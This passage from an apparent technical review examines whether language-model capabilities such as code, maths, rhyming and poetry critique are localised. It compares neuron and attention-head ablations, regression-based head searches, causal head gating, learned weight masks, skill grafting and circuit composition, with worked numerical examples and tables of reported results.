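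Hanna and colleagues saw a clearer division when they ran circuits on each other's tasks, but even then the scores were low. A grammar circuit typically recovered 11% of the model's performance on another grammar task, and a reasoning circuit 14% on another reasoning task. For circuits run on tasks from the other group, the median was between 1% and 5%. The grammar tasks separated more cleanly from the rest by this measure when they built circuits from smaller units instead of connections.

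### Why the two studies disagree

The studies by Armstrong and colleagues and by Han and colleagues differ in almost every choice that could affect the result:

| | Armstrong and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size of models | 1.5–7 billion parameters | 24–123 billion parameters |
| Categories | Languages, code and subjects | Grammar and kinds of reasoning |
| Ranking of neurons | Average activation | Estimated effect on the answer |
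| Neurons removed | 2% | 0.1% |
| Replacement | Zero | Value from the alternative problem |

The number of neurons removed explains some of the gap. When Han and colleagues removed 1% of neurons, same-domain losses were 4.7 times as large as losses on other domains, and at 5% they were 2.6 times as large. Armstrong and colleagues removed 2%, and their figures for academic subjects imply ratios of roughly 2 to 4. These numbers are fairly close, although the two papers' abstracts sound contradictory.

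The ranking probably matters even more. For academic subjects, Armstrong and colleagues averaged activations over the whole question and left out the answer choices. Most words in an exam question give little information about its subject, and a neuron that helps work out the answer may become active only at the end. Han and colleagues measured activations at that point, and counted a neuron only if it seemed to affect the answer.

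The localiser results support this explanation. Jamaa and colleagues ranked units by activation and found nothing specific to mathematics or social reasoning, while Han and colleagues found specialised neurons for both, though the evidence for social reasoning was weak. Both studies tested Mistral-Small-24B, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, so model size can't explain the disagreement. However, the studies also used different units, tasks and replacement values.

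The two teams also tested different kinds of categories. History and biology questions differ in topic, but both may require the model to recall a fact and match it to an answer option. Adding two numbers and judging whether an object will float are different operations. A model could easily have neurons for arithmetic and none for biology, in which case both teams would be right about the categories they tested.

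Researchers could test this by ranking the neurons of one large model by both methods, on both sets of questions. They would then remove the same number of neurons each time, replacing their activations with the same values. If attribution patching found separate neurons for biology and history, the earlier tests would have missed them because they relied on average activation. If it found none, the difference between topics and operations would be the better explanation.

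So far there is more evidence about code than about poetry critique. Researchers have used several methods to find neurons that matter more for code than for prose, and those neurons also seem to matter for mathematics. None of these studies tested literary judgement. The closest tasks are probably those about emotions and social norms, which belong to the domain with the weakest evidence of separate neurons. Minimal pairs for poetry critique would also be difficult to write, because judging a poem has no single correct answer.

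## Tests on attention heads

Pochinkov and Schoots separated code from general text much less cleanly when they pruned whole attention heads than when they pruned feed-forward neurons. They had ranked the heads by how active they were. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, got much sharper results by ranking heads according to how much accuracy the model lost without them. Switching off five of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6 points, but lowered its average on four general benchmarks by only 1.0 point.

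### Finding the heads by regression

The obvious way to find important heads is to switch off one at a time, but each measurement means running the model on a whole set of problems. Bair and colleagues instead switched off a random group of heads, recorded the model's accuracy, and repeated this with other groups. They then assumed that

accuracy in run i = β + Σ Φ_ij x_j + error

where β is the accuracy of the intact model, Φ_ij is 1 if head j is off in run i and 0 if it is on, and x_j is the change in accuracy from losing head j. With 1,024 heads and 100 runs, many different sets of x would fit the results. *Lasso*, a standard form of regression, chooses between them by minimising

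(1/2M) Σ error² + λ Σ |x_j|

where M is the number of runs and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large contributions. The penalty pushes most of the contributions to zero. The five heads with the most negative values are then the candidates for the task.

The method assumes that only a few heads matter much for a given task (*sparsity*) and that the damage from losing several heads is roughly the sum of the damage from losing each one alone (*additivity*).

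Suppose that a model has six heads and scores 80% when intact, and that a researcher makes four runs (all the figures are invented):

| Run | Heads switched off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 80% |
| 2 | 1, 4, 5 | 40% |
| 3 | 2, 4, 6 | 40% |
| 4 | 3, 5, 6 | 80% |

Runs 1 and 4 show no loss, and together they cover every head except head 4. If the heads' effects are additive, head 4 must account for 40 points. The researcher has identified head 4 in four runs instead of six, and the reduction is much larger in a model with a thousand heads.

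Four runs may not be enough if two heads matter. Accuracies of 50%, 70%, 50% and 70% would fit a model in which head 2 contributes 30 points and head 5 contributes 10, but they would fit equally well if head 2 contributed 20 points and heads 1 and 6 contributed 10 each. The contributions add up to 40 points in both models, so the penalty doesn't help choose between them.

The method also works poorly when heads back each other up. If heads 2 and 3 do the same job, and the model loses 40 points only when both are off, then only run 1 will show a loss. Head 1 was also off in that run, and the other three runs give no way to tell it apart from heads 2 and 3.

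### What the search costs

Bair and colleagues compared their method with two slower ones on Llama-3.1-8B. The first, a greedy search, switches off each head in turn, removes the one whose loss does the most damage, and repeats this on the remaining heads. Finding five heads this way takes about 5 × 1,024 = 5,120 evaluations. The second is faster than the greedy search because it tests each head only once and picks the five whose loss does the most damage. The table gives the accuracy lost, in points, after removing the five heads that each method found. MBPP is a collection of short Python problems, and Bair and colleagues wrote the swearing and rhyming tests themselves.

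| Task | Greedy search (5,120 evaluations) | One pass (1,024) | Regression (100–200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (GSM8K) | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 |
| Code (MBPP) | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 |

Regression matches the single pass on maths, nearly matches it on code and does worse on rhyming, using at most a fifth as many evaluations. However, that count of 100 to 200 evaluations covers only one search with the settings already chosen. To choose the settings, Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 runs, each with 1%, 2% and 5% of the heads switched off. Running all nine combinations separately would take 1,800 evaluations, which is more than testing every head once but still far fewer than the greedy search needs.

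The rankings are also noisy. Each of the 100 runs for GSM8K switched off 2% of the heads, so each head was off only about twice. On average, this search found one of the top two heads from the single pass and a third of the top five. With 300 runs, it found about half of the top five. Bair and colleagues attribute the disagreement to only two heads mattering much for maths, which leaves the other three places in the top five to heads with small effects. Removing only the two heads that matter most lowered the score by about 35 points.

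Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested additivity more directly in *ProxySPEX*. They predicted a model's accuracy from the heads that remained, using decision trees instead of a simple sum, which let them detect heads whose effects depend on each other. They applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B on history questions, searching three layers at a time. Models pruned this way kept more accuracy than models pruned with Lasso, and interactions between heads in the same layer were much stronger in the deeper layers, so additivity is only an approximation.

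Bair and colleagues found that their simpler method did about as well as ProxySPEX at finding maths heads. In 300 runs, it found heads whose removal lowered the GSM8K score by 41.1 points, compared with 41.9 points for the heads ProxySPEX found in 500 runs. The comparison was uneven because they gave ProxySPEX a tenth of its original budget but had it search only three layers, which included the two main maths heads. The researchers' goals also differed. Butler and colleagues wanted to remove many heads with little damage, so they had to know which heads could replace each other. Finding a few heads whose removal does a lot of damage doesn't require this. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), which uses a similar regression on 1,152 heads, sensibly uses the sum to rank heads without assuming that they act independently.

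### Maths, code and rhyming in six models

The full experiment covered three Llama and three Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the points lost after removing five heads, next to the intact model's score. The losses are averages over three searches.

| Model | Maths (GSM8K) | Code (MBPP) | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.8 of 32.9 | 6.9 of 32.2 | 32.7 of 41.6 |
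| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.8 of 65.7 | 10.4 of 46.2 | 20.1 of 67.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.6 of 78.5 | 11.7 of 58.4 | 18.3 of 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.7 of 63.5 | 49.0 of 53.6 | 17.4 of 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.5 of 82.6 | 34.9 of 37.6 | 27.7 of 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.3 of 45.8 | 36.0 of 36.0 | 30.1 of 56.6 |

The two families differ most on code, where the Llama models lost about a fifth of their accuracy and the Qwen models lost over 90%. Qwen may have a few heads that are essential for programming, or the damaged models may have stopped formatting their programs so the test could run them, which would also give a score near zero.

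None of these removals lowered the general average by more than 3.7 points, but some individual scores fell further. Removing Qwen2.5-7B's code heads lowered its score on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, from 80.4% to 71.3%. Removing the rhyming heads instead lowered it to 70.5%.

Rhyming is the closest task to poetry in these experiments. For rhyming in Llama-3.1-8B, all the search methods ranked the same head first, L0H29 (layer 0, head 29, both counted from zero). A head in the first layer receives little information beyond the tokens themselves, so this one may help with the spelling or sound of words. Critiquing a poem takes much more than that, and a model could presumably lose its ability to rhyme and still judge imagery or argument well.

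The swearing results are the least reliable. The losses ranged from 22% to 80%, but the test had only 12 prompts and counted the swear words in the answers. A model that refused more often would score lower even if it could still produce just as many swear words.

Removing the heads that support a capability should lower accuracy on more than one dataset that tests it, and in Llama-3.1-8B it did. Removing the heads found with GSM8K lowered accuracy on a test of simple arithmetic by 60.2 points, and removing the heads found with the arithmetic test lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 37.2 points. Removing the heads found with MBPP lowered accuracy on HumanEval, the other programming test, by 15.9 points.

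The transfer was much weaker in smaller models. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the GSM8K heads cut GSM8K accuracy by over two thirds but lowered arithmetic accuracy only from 51.7% to 49.7%. Removing the code heads lowered the HumanEval score by just 2 points in Llama-3.2-1B and 4 points in Llama-3.2-3B. Removing five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its HumanEval score by 2.7 points, so there is little evidence of heads for programming in general in the two smaller models.

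### The missing cells

Bair and colleagues don't report how removing the maths heads affected code, or how removing the code heads affected maths. They leave these cells blank in their detailed results for every model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the damage matrix looks like this:

| Heads removed | Loss on maths | Loss on code | Loss on rhyming | Loss on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 40.6 | – | – | 1.0 |
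| Code | – | 11.7 | – | 0.7 |
| Rhyming | – | – | 18.3 | 2.7 |
| Five random heads | 6.0 | 1.2 | – | 1.1 |

The diagonal values are well above the random control, but without the other cells they can't establish a double dissociation between any two tasks. The missing cells matter most for maths and code, because Armstrong and colleagues found that removing code neurons also harmed school mathematics.

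The greedy search and the single pass both tested every head on code, and neither put either of the two main maths heads in its top five. Each of these heads alone therefore probably matters less for code than the heads in the top five. This evidence is indirect, and it doesn't show how removing both would affect performance on code.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, describes heads that are important for a task but not clearly specific to it. Huang identified the five heads in GPT-2 that mattered most for continuing a repeated sequence of words. On new examples, removing them harmed this task far more than removing random heads did. But removing them also harmed arithmetic, and the difference in harm between the two tasks was not reliably larger than for random sets of heads (p = 0.08, and 0.27 in a larger rerun). Huang measured harm to arithmetic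 by the probability GPT-2 gave to the right answer, because the intact model already got every problem wrong and accuracy could not have fallen further.

Huang also found an error in existing code for removing heads. The code set part of the attention block's output to zero after the block had already mixed the heads together. The effects measured this way were almost uncorrelated with those of removing each head properly, and the two top-five lists had no heads in common. Bair and colleagues probably avoided this error, because earlier research had linked their two main maths heads to arithmetic. To check that their result didn't depend on using zeros, they also replaced each head's output with its average, and the GSM8K score still fell by 36.3 points.

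### Do larger models localise more?

Bair and colleagues' results don't support a general rule that capabilities are more localised in larger models. The researchers conclude that they are, on the grounds that removing five heads does more damage in larger models. But Qwen2.5-7B lost 60.5 points on GSM8K, while Qwen2.5-14B lost only 23.3. Among the Llama models, the loss on maths rose between 1 and 3 billion parameters and then stopped rising, while the loss on rhyming fell with size.

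Part of the apparent trend arises because larger models have more accuracy to lose. As a share of the original score, the loss on GSM8K fell with size in the Llama models, from 69% to 62% to 52%. In the Qwen models it was 50%, 73% and 51%.

However, five heads make up 1% of the heads in Llama-3.2-1B and only 0.5% in Llama-3.1-8B, so similar damage in the larger model could count as stronger localisation. The intact 14-billion-parameter Qwen model also did much worse on GSM8K than the 7-billion one, which probably reflects how the test parsed the models' answers more than their ability at maths. Six models from two families are too few to settle the question.

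### Heads that serve many tasks

The search also repeatedly found a few heads that mattered for several tasks. Bair and colleagues call these *universal heads*, and they excluded them from the task lists and studied them separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing head L1H29 alone lowered average accuracy by 81 points on maths, 63 on code and 38 on the general benchmarks. The model could no longer solve any of the programming problems. On MBPP it kept writing the same function, a test for prime numbers, whatever the question was.

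The name "universal" is a slight exaggeration, since removing L1H29 barely affected rhyming and swearing. Those tests involve listing words, which may depend less on whatever this head does. Another universal head, L0H31, directs nearly all its attention to the marker at the start of the text. In many models, this marker receives attention that isn't needed elsewhere.

These heads are good evidence for a shared core. Bair and colleagues had already filtered out the heads that would have caused large general losses, which partly explains why the losses in the main results are small. The filter is reasonable for finding specialised heads, but the heads that remain can't show how much of the model is specialised.

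A search for heads involved in hazardous knowledge found a different kind of shared head. The search used WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.2-1B, it returned the same head, L0H22, for all three subjects. Removing this head lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 56.5% to 26.0%, about the level of guessing. But accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam with the same format, also fell to about the level of guessing, while maths and code scores hardly changed. Llama-3.2-3B had two heads like this.

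Bair and colleagues suggest that these heads handle the format of the questions. Results on the ARC Challenge, which is also a multiple-choice exam, support this. Removing L0H22 barely affected performance on its science questions. The standard software for these benchmarks scores MMLU and WMDP by the letter of the answer, but ARC by its full wording, so L0H22 may help the model match an answer to its letter. Someone who had tested only the biology questions could easily have concluded that L0H22 was a head for dangerous biology, so any test of separability has to vary the format as well as the subject.

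In Llama-3.1-8B, the search found no such format heads and no strong subject heads. Removing the top five heads for each WMDP subject lowered scores by 0.5 to 3.2 points. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' finding that academic subjects have no dedicated neurons, though here too the knowledge may be stored in small sets of feed-forward neurons, which a search over heads can't find.

### Why two heads can matter so much for arithmetic

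Bair and colleagues go too far, at least for maths, when they describe capabilities as "implemented by" small sets of heads. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) had already found that the two main heads in Llama3-8B, an earlier version of the model, copy information about the numbers in a prompt to the last position in the text. Given "226 − 68 =", for example, L16H21 copies information about the first number and L15H13 copies information about the second. A third head copies the minus sign.

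Feed-forward neurons in the middle and later layers, not the attention heads, do the subtraction by combining many rough rules. One neuron, for example, is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of the numbers in that range. Many such rules together favour 158. Nikankin and colleagues reproduced an average of 96% of the model's performance on the four basic operations with circuits that had only 6 to 20 attention heads each but included every feed-forward block.

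The two heads are necessary for much of the model's arithmetic, but they are far from sufficient for it, so they are not a self-contained maths module. Their role is closer to fetching the numbers than to calculating with them. Such heads aren't necessary for every problem either, since Llama-3.1-8B still solved about 38% of GSM8K without its five maths heads. Code may depend on them too, because a program that adds two variables also requires the model to fetch two values, but there are no results for code with the maths heads removed.

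*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) found many more heads that help with maths. The researchers gave each head in four Llama models a gate between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). They trained the gates to make the model predict correct solutions as well as possible, once with slight pressure to keep heads on and once with slight pressure to turn them off. A head that stays on despite the pressure to turn it off is helping with the task.

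By this test, 53% of heads helped with maths, compared with 26% for a set of grammar tasks and 27% for common-sense questions. These figures don't fit well with sparsity. Training can select different heads each time, but even the heads that helped with maths in all ten repetitions made up 25% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, or about 260. The contrast with Bair and colleagues' five heads is partly because the two teams asked different questions. A head can improve the model's predictions a little without being one of the few whose removal ruins the answer. Nam and colleagues also trained on full written solutions, which require English and mathematical notation as well as arithmetic.

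The grammar results are evidence against additivity. Only about 1% of heads helped in every repetition, but around 70% helped in at least one. The models evidently contain several sets of heads that can each do the task, and whether a particular head matters depends on which others are on. Removing heads one at a time could therefore make all of them look unimportant.

Nam and colleagues found a clear separation between two ways of asking for the same thing. They presented simple word tasks, such as giving the plural of a noun, either as ten examples to imitate or as a written instruction with a single example. They trained the gates on five tasks to ruin performance with one kind of prompt and preserve it with the other, then tested them on a sixth. With gates trained to ruin performance on instructions, accuracy on plurals fell from 98% to 0% for instructions but only to 92% for examples.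 With the opposite gates, it fell to 0% for examples and to 21% for instructions. The separation was cleaner for some of the other tasks. These results show that a model can rely on different heads in two tests of the same ability.

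## Learned weight masks: sub-networks that suffice for a task

Nam and colleagues trained one gate for each attention head. Csordás and colleagues had already done something similar for single weights, which can separate two tasks even if they share every neuron. Suppose that a neuron's total input is

0.8 × (signal from a bracket detector) + 0.7 × (signal from a rhyme detector)

and that brackets appear only in code and rhymes only in poems. The neuron is active for both, so switching it off harms both. Deleting only the weight of 0.8 harms code and leaves poetry alone. The two tasks still share whatever the neuron sends onwards, so this separates only part of the path.

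### Learning which weights to keep

Even a small network has far too many subsets of weights to test one by one. Csordás and colleagues let gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, choose the subset:

1. Train the network on all the tasks, then freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight a number l, called a logit. The probability of keeping the weight is σ(l), where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. These probabilities start at 0.9.
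3. Take examples of one task only. Draw a random keep-or-drop decision for each weight, run the network with the kept weights, and adjust the logits to reduce the loss.
4. At the end, keep every weight whose probability is above 0.5. This list of decisions is the *mask*.

The random draw in step 3 is a *Gumbel-sigmoid* sample:

s = σ((l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ)

U₁ and U₂ are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1, and τ is a constant. The network keeps the weight if s is above 0.5, which happens with probability σ(l). This binary decision has no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of s instead. The mask has to be binary because fractional values could rescale the weights and change what the network computes.

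The loss also includes a penalty for keeping weights:

total loss = task loss + α Σ l

If α is too small, the mask keeps weights that the task doesn't need, so tasks seem to share more weights than they do. If α is too large, the mask removes weights that the task needs. Csordás and colleagues raised α until accuracy on the full set of tasks began to fall, then lowered it slightly.

Running the network with only the kept weights tests whether they are sufficient for the task. Running it with the *inverted mask*, which removes those weights and keeps all the others, tests whether they are necessary for the task and whether the network can perform the other task without them.

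Two measures compare the masks for two tasks. *Intersection over union* (IoU), also called the Jaccard index, divides the number of shared weights by the number of weights in at least one of the masks. *Intersection over minimum* (IoMin) divides the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller mask. Suppose that addition uses 100 weights and multiplication uses 380, with 80 in common. The IoU is 80/400, or 20%, which suggests that the tasks are mostly separate. The IoMin is 80/100, or 80%, because most of the addition weights also serve multiplication.

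### Two operations, or one operation twice

Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to add or multiply two numbers below 100 and give the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input specified the operation. Other networks did the double addition described earlier, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. The table shows accuracy in percent with inverted masks. The intact networks scored about 100%, and guessing would score 1%.

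| Tasks | Network | Weights removed | Same task | Other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add, multiply | Feedforward | Addition | 13 | 69 |
| Add, multiply | Feedforward | Multiplication | 17 | 20 |
| Add, multiply | Recurrent | Addition | 2 | 6 |
| Add, multiply | Recurrent | Multiplication | 2 | 1 |
| Add twice | Feedforward | First sum | 20 | 94 |
| Add twice | Feedforward | Second sum | 21 | 92 |
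| Add twice | Recurrent | First sum | 2 | 100 |
| Add twice | Recurrent | Second sum | 2 | 99 |

Addition and multiplication were only partly separate. The feedforward network could still multiply fairly well without its addition weights, but it could do neither operation without its multiplication weights, of which there were 3.8 times as many. The recurrent network lost both operations when either set was removed. There was some specialisation, though, since the two masks overlapped less in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers. With only its addition weights, the feedforward network added the numbers even when the input specified multiplication.

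The two additions separated much more cleanly than addition and multiplication did, even though both additions are the same operation. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing between tasks depends more on whether the tasks use the same inputs and outputs than on whether they are alike. To check that their method could detect sharing, they copied one addition's input and output weights to the other, so that nothing in the hidden layers distinguished the two. The masks then overlapped almost completely in those layers.

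Separate weights can therefore mean that a network has learned the same thing twice. A language model might have one set of weights for matching brackets in Python and another for matching quotation marks in an essay, though both do much the same job. Writing code and critiquing poetry use the same vocabulary, so they are more like addition and multiplication than like the two sums. But some tokens are common in code and rare in criticism, so the inputs to the two tasks are partly separate too.

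Spare capacity also seems to encourage duplication. In another experiment, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels were scrambled differently for each task. Only the first layer had to change between tasks, and the researchers reset it each time. The network could have reused all its later layers, but it shared few weights between tasks until it began to run out of free ones.

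### Commands and image classes

SCAN is a dataset of commands such as "jump twice", which a network has to translate into moves such as JUMP JUMP. Csordás and colleagues trained a recurrent network and a small transformer on the full range of commands, then learned masks on restricted subsets. In one subset, "jump" appeared only by itself, while other verbs appeared in combinations such as "walk twice". If the network had a general rule for "twice", the weights it needed for "walk twice" should also have worked for "jump twice". But with the mask applied, accuracy fell sharply on the "jump" combinations missing from the subset. In the recurrent network, the mask had removed almost half of the output-layer weights for JUMP.

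The researchers take this as evidence that the networks had separate weights for particular combinations. The penalty may instead have made the search discard a general rule because a shortcut using fewer weights was enough for the subset. Either way, a mask learned from a narrow sample of code may omit weights the model uses to write other programs.

Csordás and colleagues also found weights specific to single classes in image networks trained on CIFAR-10. They learned one mask with all ten classes and another with one class left out, keeping the output layer the same. In a simple network, accuracy on the missing class fell by 40–60%, and in a much deeper one it fell by almost 100% for some classes. Accuracy on the other classes barely changed. When the missing class was "airplane", the network tended to classify airplanes as birds or ships, whose images also often have blue backgrounds.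 By contrast, Hod and colleagues almost never found clusters of neurons specific to a class.

However, this experiment probably overstates the separation. With no airplanes in the data, "airplane" is always a wrong answer, so removing weights that lead to it can improve the mask's accuracy. Some of the loss may come from suppressing that answer.

### Masks in language models

Recent studies have found masks for some narrow functions in language models. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) looks for weights that predict the next token from the current token alone. In GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to about 1 billion parameters, about 10 million weights were enough, and keeping more hardly improved the match to bigram predictions. The search therefore works in fairly large models, although bigram prediction is far simpler than writing code.

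*Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) finds masks for different personas without training them, by scoring weights on how large they are and on the activations that reach them. Masks scored separately can overlap, so one version of the method prevents this by giving each weight only to whichever of two opposed personas has the higher score for it. Overlap is unavoidable if the masks are large enough. For example, two masks that each keep 60% of the weights must share at least 20% of all the weights.

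Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, directly compared weights with neurons. They tried to remove small groups of facts from GPT-2, such as that a house is a building. They searched only the upper half of the layers for the smallest set of weights whose *removal* would make the model's predictions of these facts uncertain while preserving its predictions on other facts and on ordinary text. The table shows how much perplexity rose in the smallest GPT-2, averaged over seven groups of 11 to 19 facts. Before any removal, perplexity was 162 on the chosen facts, 73 on other facts and 38 on ordinary text.

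| Removed | Share removed | Chosen facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights found by the search | 1.4% | 590.9 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Neurons found by the search | 4.7% | 715.9 | 22.2 | 4.1 |
| Random weights | 1.4% | 24.3 | 14.6 | 2.2 |
| Random neurons | 4.7% | 23.8 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

Removing weights suppressed the chosen facts with almost no other damage, but removing neurons harmed other facts more than random removal did. We would expect this if different facts use different connections through the same neurons. It could also happen because a search over weights has many more options, and so more ways to meet all the objectives at once.

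The weight masks were also surprisingly inconsistent. When Bayazit and colleagues repeated the search for the same facts with a different random start, the two sets of weights had a Jaccard index (the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either) of only 3–4%. Two random sets of this size would have an index of about 0.7%. In the image networks of Csordás and colleagues, repeated searches gave an index of 93%.

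A low overlap between a code mask and a poetry mask is therefore not enough to show that the two capabilities are separate. If the masks from two searches for code overlap by only 4%, a 3% overlap between code and poetry masks is no sign of separation. Researchers need to run the search several times for each task and check whether masks for the same task overlap more than masks for different tasks.

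The inconsistency probably arises because many different sets of weights can serve the same function. Removing three of these sets together raised perplexity on the chosen facts about five times as much as removing one, though it also did some harm to other facts. Removing only the weights common to all three had little effect. Csordás and colleagues also saw signs of spare sub-networks. When they removed one sum's weights from the hidden layers only, the network still got about 90% of both sums right.

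Bayazit and colleagues then trained the damaged model to answer common-sense questions, including some that required the missing facts. When they trained only a new output layer, accuracy on those questions was 14.4 points lower than for the intact model with the same training, compared with 3.2 points after random removal. When they retrained the whole model, the gap was 3.6 points. The removal seems to have made the knowledge harder to use, but retraining the whole model made up for much of the loss.

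### Grafting a skill onto another model

Masks can also locate what a model learns in *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a particular task. *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models* (2026) searches for the smallest part of the change in weights that preserves the new behaviour. The idea resembles *skill grafting*, which Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*. They combined a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning:

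grafted weight = original weight + m × (fine-tuned weight − original weight)

The mask m is 1 for weights that take their new value and 0 for the rest. In RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, changing only 0.01% of the weights (fewer than 8,500) recovered over 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy on each of 13 tasks. When judging whether film reviews were positive, the grafted model, which has only those weights changed, scored 92.4%, against 92.3% for the fully fine-tuned model. Random sets of the same number of weights did much worse.

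The 8,500 grafted weights are not enough on their own to understand a review, because they adapt abilities that the rest of the model already has. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the remaining weights to zero instead of their original values, even masks that kept 90% of the weights failed. Two skills could therefore have entirely separate grafts and still depend on the same weights in the rest of the model.

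The result also depends on the training method. Small grafts failed when the researchers fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, a standard training algorithm, unless they added a penalty for changing the weights. When they trained one model on eight tasks together, the grafts worked with either algorithm and overlapped little. Grafts for similar tasks overlapped slightly more, and each graft mainly improved accuracy on its own task and similar tasks. But even random grafts would hardly overlap when each contains one weight in 10,000, so the selective effects on accuracy are better evidence of separation than the low overlap.

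### Combining sub-networks

If skills are modular, combining the parts for two skills should give a model that has both. Panigrahi and colleagues tried this with groups of tasks, and the combined model kept around 70% of the accuracy gained in fine-tuning, without much benefit to unrelated tasks. Training the combined parts for ten more steps raised this to about 80%.

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, tested combinations inside a single model. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters to edit strings of symbols in ten ways, then learned a mask for each operation. The masks applied to neuron activations instead of weights, and replaced each dropped activation with its average. To check the method, they applied it to small transformers built from known programs, and it recovered every neuron in the correct circuits.

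Most pairs of masks had an IoU of 0.20 to 0.30. The masks for reversing a string, swapping its ends and moving its first symbol to the end overlapped more, with IoUs of 0.36 to 0.42. These circuits were comparatively poor at other operations, so circuits that shared more neurons did not necessarily share abilities. Chance may explain part of the larger overlaps, because the largest mask kept 39% of the activations, and two random masks of that size would have an IoU of 0.24.

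Some combinations of circuits could do tasks that neither circuit could do alone. For example, the circuits for repeating a whole string and for reversing one both failed at "echo", which means repeating the last symbol of a string, but together they got it right 78% of the time. Adding a circuit could also reduce accuracy. The circuit for reversing strings was right 96% of the time on its own, but only 45% after the researchers added the circuit for swapping the ends.

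Mondorf and colleagues see some modularity in these results. However, the full model could already echo, and adding any neurons to a circuit brings it closer to the full model. Adding the same number of random neurons to the repeating circuit would show whether the reversing circuit contributed anything specific. Earlier studies also combined a handful of circuits at most, according to *CircuitTree* (2026), which builds a syllable recogniser from circuits for individual speech sounds.

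### When the search builds the sub-network

The main objection to learned masks is that searching for a mask is a form of training. Suppose a neuron in an untrained network has random incoming weights of 0.9, −0.8 and 0.9 from inputs A, B and C. Removing the weight from B leaves a neuron that adds A and C. The intact network never computed that sum, but a mask search could create it by deletion if it helped with the task.

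*SCoPE* (2026) deliberately uses masks for training, with a different mask for each task over the same fixed random weights. *Double-Scoring* (2026) also finds masks that make random networks classify medical images. Its masks for related tasks overlap substantially, even though the underlying weights are untrained, and many different masks produce similar behaviour. Therefore, neither a mask's good performance nor a sensible pattern of overlap between masks is enough to show how a trained model works.

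Csordás and colleagues argue that this problem should be smaller in a trained network, where the easiest way to do a task is usually to keep the weights that already do it. They tested this by applying a mask to only the early or only the late layers. If the mask had created a new method, the masked layers should no longer have worked with the unmasked ones. In most cases accuracy fell only a little, although it fell much more when they masked the early layers of a large double-addition network.

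Agreement with a different method can also help show that a search found a role the neurons already had. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, learned which neurons to change in an older recurrent language model, and what values to give them, to switch a verb between singular and plural. Changing about 5 of the 1,300 neurons at the subject of the sentence worked 89% of the time. Learning values gives the search even more freedom than learning a mask does. But when the researchers changed neurons at every word, their search also found two neurons that earlier researchers had identified by switching off one neuron at a time, so the role of those two was not simply a product of the search.

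The most direct control is to repeat the search on a random network. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) did this in *Break It Down* for image networks and for BERT-Small, a small language model. BERT-Small had to pick the odd one out of four sentences, for example when only three had both a singular subject and a singular verb. The researchers learned separate masks for checking the subject and the verb. In the trained models, removing the weights for one check usually harmed that check more than the other.

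In random networks, the search could still find weights that performed one check and not the other, but removing them did not produce the expected pattern. The random image networks fell to chance on everything, and the random BERT-Small often did worse on the check whose weights remained. Inverting the mask to remove the weights it found therefore gives much stronger evidence than the mask alone. All the language results for trained models differed significantly from the random control, but three of the six results for the main image network did not. Pretraining on general text also made the separation more consistent in BERT-Small.

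This control was somewhat too easy to beat. For each trained model, Lepori and colleagues tried 24 combinations of search settings and chose the one that gave the clearest separation on validation data. They reused those settings for the random networks instead of tuning them separately. A random network also has far fewer useful features for a mask to combine than a large language model does. A harder test for code would be to run the full search on a similar model trained on text without any code. If the masked model could program just as well, the search would have created that ability instead of locating an existing one.

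## Abilities that share neurons but use different directions

Weight masks and neuron ablation can both miss a separation between two abilities that use all the same neurons and differ only in their pattern of activity.

Suppose that two neurons carry a code signal c and a poetry signal p. The first neuron's activation is c + p and the second's is c − p. On a graph with one neuron on each axis, code moves the point along one diagonal and poetry moves it along the other, at right angles. Later layers can recover the code signal by averaging the two neurons and the poetry signal by taking half their difference. The table shows what they recover when c = 4 and p = 2:

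| Removed | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Code signal | Poetry signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Neuron 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Code diagonal | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Poetry diagonal | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

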